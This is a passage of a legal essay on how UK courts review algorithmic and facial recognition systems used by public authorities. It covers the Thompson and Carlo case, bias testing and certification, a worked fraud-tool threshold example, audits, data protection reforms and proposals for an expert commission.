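The courts took more than five years to return to the use of AI in public decisions, according to *AI and Policing* on the barristers' blog Panopticon. The new case began with an actual misidentification. In February 2024 a Metropolitan Police camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted they had the right man, but they still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

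Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued the Metropolitan Police. The force reviewed its policy, replaced it in September 2024 and agreed to pay Thompson a settlement. The claimants then challenged the new policy, arguing that it still left officers too free to choose where to use the cameras. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), Lord Justice Holgate and Mrs Justice Farbey dismissed the claim. The new policy limited live facial recognition to three kinds of operation and had detailed rules on who could be on a watchlist and where cameras could go. It therefore avoided the faults that the Court of Appeal had found in South Wales. This fits Williams's view that a judgment against one authority can guide others, although the Metropolitan Police adopted this policy only after Thompson and Carlo sued.

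The decision does not change the law on testing for bias. The claimants raised no issue under the PSED, and the judges said that their lawyer had "no more than faintly asserted" a risk of racial discrimination. They accepted, however, that a policy with discriminatory effects could fail the requirement to be in accordance with the law. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, says that significant questions remain unanswered because the challenge was framed narrowly.

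It is unclear whether the 2023 test is still adequate. Nobody disputed its results or referred the judges to the text of the NPL's report. The largest watchlist mentioned in the judgment's account of the test had 10,000 people, while the police watchlists between September 2024 and May 2025 had between 13,419 and 19,199. Longer watchlists produced more false matches in the test, but the police had raised the threshold to 0.64 in July 2024, which reduces false matches.

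The results on the street were much better than those in South Wales. From January to early September 2024, the system produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of its alerts were false. None of the 453 alerts in the rest of that year was false, and there were 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025. But the judgment does not break these figures down by race or sex, so, like Edgell's, they can't show whether the system is biased. Only four of the 12 false alerts in 2025 led to no contact with the person concerned, so the human check presumably didn't stop officers from approaching someone in the other eight cases.

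The judges also took a narrow view of expert evidence. The claimants' expert, Martin Utley, estimated that the policy's rules on crime hotspots would allow cameras in 85% of London. He later revised this to 62% of its roads and paths. The police put the usable part of the hotspots at 7.6%. The judges refused to admit Utley's reports because the share of London covered did not show whether the policy was clear enough to be lawful. They repeated an earlier court's statement that expert evidence "is rarely reasonably required" in judicial review.

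That is hard to reconcile with Williams's expectation that judges will have to engage closely with technical evidence. The two may still be compatible, since Utley was writing about geography, not the software's accuracy. In a claim under the PSED, a court might need someone like Jain to explain what a reasonable authority would have investigated. Big Brother Watch has since been raising money for an appeal, according to its page *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*.

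Another case from 2026 suggests that *Bridges* should not be read as imposing a general duty on authorities to collect statistics, although the case did not involve software. 1COR's *David Manknell KC and Edward Waldegrave in successful defence* (2026) describes a bisexual asylum seeker who argued unsuccessfully that the PSED required the Home Secretary to carry out "statistical monitoring" of accommodation for LGBT+ asylum seekers.

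Parliament may eventually set more detailed rules for facial recognition. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, published by the Home Office on 4 November 2026, the government promised new legislation and an independent watchdog for police use of this and future technologies.

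## Checking a system before and during use

After *Bridges*, an authority that buys software has to take reasonable steps to find out whether it is biased, even if the supplier keeps its training data secret. Williams proposes a way to do this. She also considers how to decide whether a system's results are good enough, a question the judges did not have to answer.

### The kitemark

An authority could demand the training data as part of its contract, but Williams thinks this may be commercially unrealistic. The supplier could describe the data instead, but the authority would have to trust the description, and the supplier might fear that a thorough one would reveal what it wanted to protect. She therefore suggests that an outside body inspect the data in confidence, as the patent office does with commercially sensitive material. A system that passed would carry a "kitemark", and an authority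 that used it "would then comply with the PSED" (the public sector equality duty).

The Court of Appeal left room for certification when it mentioned independent verification as one way the police could have checked for bias. But it also held that the duty is non-delegable and continuing, so a certificate probably can't settle the matter by itself, and Williams seems to claim too much on this point. An authority can ask experts to test its software, as two police forces later asked the National Physical Laboratory, but it still has to read the results, work out whether they apply to its own plans and decide what to do about them. Unless Parliament made certificates conclusive, an authority that filed one without reading it would probably be in breach.

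A certificate would also cover only the system the inspectors saw. Suppliers update their software and users change its settings, as the Metropolitan Police did when it raised its match threshold in 2024. Some unfairness comes from how the software is used. If the police put most of their cameras where one ethnic group lives, innocent members of that group will face more false matches, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Balanced training data does not guarantee balanced results either. It would be safer for the inspectors to run the system on cases with known answers and report the error rates for each group, along with the version and settings they tested.

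Even so, a kitemark could save a lot of work, because one thorough inspection would help every authority that bought the product. The inspectors might also see data that no single buyer could obtain. The number of systems may be manageable too. According to Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state*, the charity's register of tools used in administrative decisions had 55 entries as of 2025, though there may be others that nobody has found.

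### Two settings for a fraud tool

The inspectors would need to know what to measure. In her 2024 slides, Williams says that metrics show how systems can "succeed differently" as well as fail. She quotes a draft of the EU's AI Act, which called for "an appropriate level of accuracy", and asks which metric this referred to.

A hypothetical tool looks for fraud in 10,000 benefit claims, 200 of which are fraudulent. It gives each claim a risk score, and someone sets the threshold at which a claim is flagged. The threshold is low in setting A and high in setting B.

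| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| **Claims flagged** | 1,000 | 200 |
| **Fraudulent claims caught** | 180 | 120 |
| **Fraudulent claims missed** | 20 | 80 |
| **Honest claims flagged** | 820 | 80 |
| **Sensitivity (share of frauds caught)** | 90% | 60% |
| **Precision (share of flags that are right)** | 18% | 60% |
| **Accuracy (share of all claims classified correctly)** | 91.6% | 98.4% |

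B is more accurate, but accuracy is a poor measure here. Nearly all the claims are honest, so a tool that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.

The better setting depends on what happens after a flag. If an official spends ten minutes checking each flagged claim and the claimant notices nothing, setting A takes about 133 more hours of work than B and finds 60 more frauds, which may well be worth it. If a flag stops the payment immediately, A would cut off 820 honest people and B would cut off 80. A would therefore wrongly stop 740 more payments to catch the 60 extra frauds, or about 12 for each. To justify choosing A, the authority would have to believe that missing one fraud was more than 12 times as bad as leaving an honest claimant without money.

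Williams suggests that judges could organise this kind of comparison around the three questions of proportionality: suitability, necessity and fair balance. Suitability asks whether the metric fits the system's purpose. Her list of metrics begins with sensitivity for systems that detect threats, and with specificity (the share of harmless cases the system leaves alone) for systems that screen cases before a closer look.

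Suitability does little to separate the two settings, because both catch fraud and Williams wrote in 2021 that a measure may pass this part of the test as long as there is "not nothing" to connect means and ends. Necessity is more useful, because if a ten-minute check can tell an honest claim from a fraudulent one, the authority hardly needs to stop the payment before checking.

If no such check is available, the answer depends on fair balance. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Williams contrasts him with Lord Hoffmann, who replied that "the figures matter" and that a system which freed a thousand guilty people might not protect the public. Setting B lets 60 more frauds through than setting A but spares 740 honest people, and Blackstone's ratio would justify this if it spared only six.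 But Blackstone was writing about criminal punishment, and neither he nor Hoffmann offers a ratio for stopped benefit payments. Williams calls her proposal only "the beginnings of a theory". It could help a court reject an extreme choice, such as stopping payments under setting A, but it would often leave several acceptable ones.

Precision would also change with the caseload, as it did with the suns and bolts. If a second authority used setting B on 10,000 claims that included only 20 frauds, precision would drop from 60% to about 13%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. A kitemark that recorded the first authority's precision would badly mislead the second, which would have to test the tool on its own claims.

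### Who chooses the setting

A supplier could make this choice for the authority by delivering the tool with setting B switched on. Williams would presumably object, since she wants authorities themselves to make the policy choices in a system's design. In her slides she quotes the statistician Richard Berk and his colleagues, who say that computer scientists can clarify such trade-offs but should not have to make them, because that is a job for "legal and political processes".

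If judges show authorities "slightly less deference" over these decisions, Williams accepts this as necessary to keep them accountable. But Berk's point could support the opposite conclusion. If the balance between missed fraud and stopped payments is political, an elected government has a better claim to set it than a judge. The two views are compatible if judges insist that the authority makes the choice itself, knowing the error rates, and then allow it a fairly wide range of options.

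So far there is limited evidence that judges are becoming less deferential. In *The Inscrutable Code* (2025), Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott, a human rights researcher at Oxford, and Lilian Edwards, who worked with Williams on the 2021 briefing, review litigation over government software during the pandemic. They report that the courts decided these cases without examining the software in detail and often deferred to the government. They count *Bridges* as a hopeful exception. They also give a further reason for less deference. Judges sometimes defer because Parliament has already scrutinised a measure, but Parliament rarely examines the software that departments use.

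### Comparing predictions with results

Williams's proposed duty to check predictions against the facts would also apply here. Officials using the fraud tool would have to investigate each flagged claim before stopping any payments. This would protect the 820 honest people flagged under setting A. If officials recorded the results, they would learn that only 18% of the flags were right.

Officials would learn nothing about the frauds the tool had missed, because nobody investigates unflagged claims. Under setting A, 20 frauds remain among 9,000 unflagged claims, or one in 450. Officials would have to check a random sample of several thousand of these claims to find even a handful of frauds.

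Stanford scholars David Freeman Engstrom (later Williams's co-author) and Daniel Ho made a related proposal, which they call prospective benchmarking, in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020). An agency would set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide without the software, and compare the results with those from the rest of the caseload. Because the sample is random, a large difference between the two groups is probably due to the software.

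This method can reveal when officials defer to the tool too readily. If officials who see its flags stop 9% of payments and those who don't see them stop 2%, the flags are evidently changing their decisions. The comparison can also be used for visas and other decisions where nobody can establish afterwards who was right, but then it shows only that officials and software disagree. The method is less informative about rare events. A sample of 500 claims would contain about ten frauds, too few to estimate reliably how many the tool misses.

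Appeals are another source of information. The Law Commission plans to study the internal reviews that public bodies carry out when someone disputes a decision, partly to help those bodies learn from the cases that reviewers and courts correct. These reviews decide many more benefit, immigration and tax cases than courts and tribunals do. Appeals and reviews can't replace a random sample, though, because they cover only the decisions that people challenge, and nobody appeals when the tool misses a fraud.

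### Impact assessments, audits and records

Williams would develop the existing grounds of judicial review, whereas Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards also want a new legal requirement that departments assess an automated system's effects on data protection, equality and human rights before deploying it. A department could not use a system that fell short of the legal minimum. It would revisit the assessment periodically to decide whether to keep using the system.

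The main attraction of these checks is that they would shift the burden of proof to the government and its suppliers, who would have to show that a system was lawful before it affected anyone. At present, an individual claimant has to discover the error and persuade officials to correct it, although the government and its suppliers have most of the information. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards point to several models for such checks, including Canada's questionnaire for government departments and a Dutch method for mapping risks to human rights.

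They acknowledge that suppliers may have too much influence over the assessment and that officials may treat it as a box to tick. A superficial assessment could make an unlawful system look lawful. There are hundreds of competing proposals for what an assessment should contain, and it is not settled who would review the assessments. Data protection law already requires some authorities to consult the Information Commissioner before certain high-risk processing, but in 2022 the government acknowledged that compliance was low.

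For systems already in use, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose combining algorithmic auditing with the duty of candour, which obliges a public authority to give the court the relevant facts in a judicial review. Specialists would examine a system's code, data, results and use in practice, and technical experts would help the judge interpret the audit. This would deal with one of the main obstacles to system-level review, because a claimant who knew only her own case could bring the whole system's record before the court. But candour presumably helps most when an authority already has an audit to disclose. An authority that had never measured its error rates would have little to disclose, so the proposal seems to need a separate duty to audit.

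In her slides, Williams uses the Post Office scandal to illustrate the problem of missing records. In 2000 the Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon, which reported shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office denied that the software was at fault and successfully prosecuted several people who ran its branches. In 2019 it settled a civil claim by 555 branch operators for £58 million.

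Part of the explanation is a legal presumption that a computer is working properly unless someone proves otherwise. Williams presents a proposal by the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues to replace this presumption with a two-stage process. A party relying on computer evidence would first disclose known bugs, audits, error reports and changes to the system. If these gave grounds for doubt, that party would have to prove that the faults did not affect the evidence. Marshall's group was writing about court evidence generally, but an authority in a judicial review would need the same records. Williams adds that somebody has to keep them from the start. She describes a tool from a research project called RAInS that records how developers build and change a system throughout its life.

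### Fully automated decisions and the duty to inquire

The data protection rules have moved away from checks made in advance. The old Article 22 allowed fully automated decisions if people consented, but a public authority could seldom rely on consent because people are rarely free to refuse. Williams therefore concluded that an authority would need specific legislation that authorised the automation and included safeguards.

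The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. An authority still needs a legal power to make the decision, but for most kinds of personal data it no longer needs specific legislation to automate it fully. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Huq explains that Article 22C gives rights to anyone affected by a significant, fully automated decision. They can find out about the decision, comment on it, have a human step in and challenge the result.

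These rights help someone who has received a mistaken decision. But each belongs to one person and concerns one decision, and none requires the authority to publish error rates. Before the change, an authority could fully automate a significant decision only if legislation allowed it, which gave Parliament a chance to examine the plan, but Parliament no longer has that chance for most data.

Article 22C does not cover decisions in which an official is meaningfully involved. For these, Huq relies on a duty that the House of Lords set out in *Tameside* in 1976, where Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the information he needs. The Education Secretary had ordered a council to go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools because he doubted that it could select pupils in time if teachers refused to help, but he had not found out whether it could manage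 without them. Huq argues that when software strongly influences a decision, the decision-maker must also take reasonable steps to find out whether the software is suitable and reliable.

The duty is not limited to protected characteristics, so it could help the claimants with irregular earnings in the earlier example, whom the PSED might not protect. But it is hard to enforce, because a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is adequate for AI and suggests a stricter one where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a tool, the more the tool's reliability matters. An official who stopped payments under setting A without knowing that 82% of its flags were wrong would probably fail even the existing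 test.

### A commission for algorithms

Most of these proposals need an expert body to inspect systems, set standards or review assessments. Lord Sales has been interested in creating one for several years. In a lecture published as Sales (2020), *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, he compared society to a frog in slowly heating water, which notices the danger too late, and said that there is often no one to blame. Such harm may never produce a claimant with a clear grievance. He proposed an "Algorithm Commission", which Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards describe as a body to instruct the government, Parliament and the courts about automated systems.

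Despite this, Sales still saw a role for judicial review, as the adaptations he suggested in 2025 show. Williams takes a similar position, since her kitemark also depends on an expert body and she wants judges to develop the law alongside it. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, after finding that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation.

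The Law Commission could recommend a legal framework for these checks. In September 2025 it described a coherent framework for automated decisions as arguably "the most significant current challenge in public law". It did not explain in detail why judicial review is poorly suited to scrutinising such decisions, so its view does not directly answer Williams's argument that the existing grounds of judicial review can adapt.

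The project is to begin by studying the main systems in government and the legal barriers they face, then move on to general solutions and work with particular departments. It could produce an overarching legal framework, separate reforms for individual departments or a guide to good practice.

Delay is a problem because authorities continue to adopt systems in the meantime. In *Judicial Review of AI in UK Government*, Tomlinson and Thomas argue that there have been too few judgments to make the law predictable. They warn that public bodies may roll out systems widely and later discover they are unlawful, or come to depend on systems whose legality is unclear. The Law Commission's *Product liability* paper brought another project from the same programme to public consultation on 8 October 2026, but the project on automated decisions does not appear to have produced a consultation paper yet.
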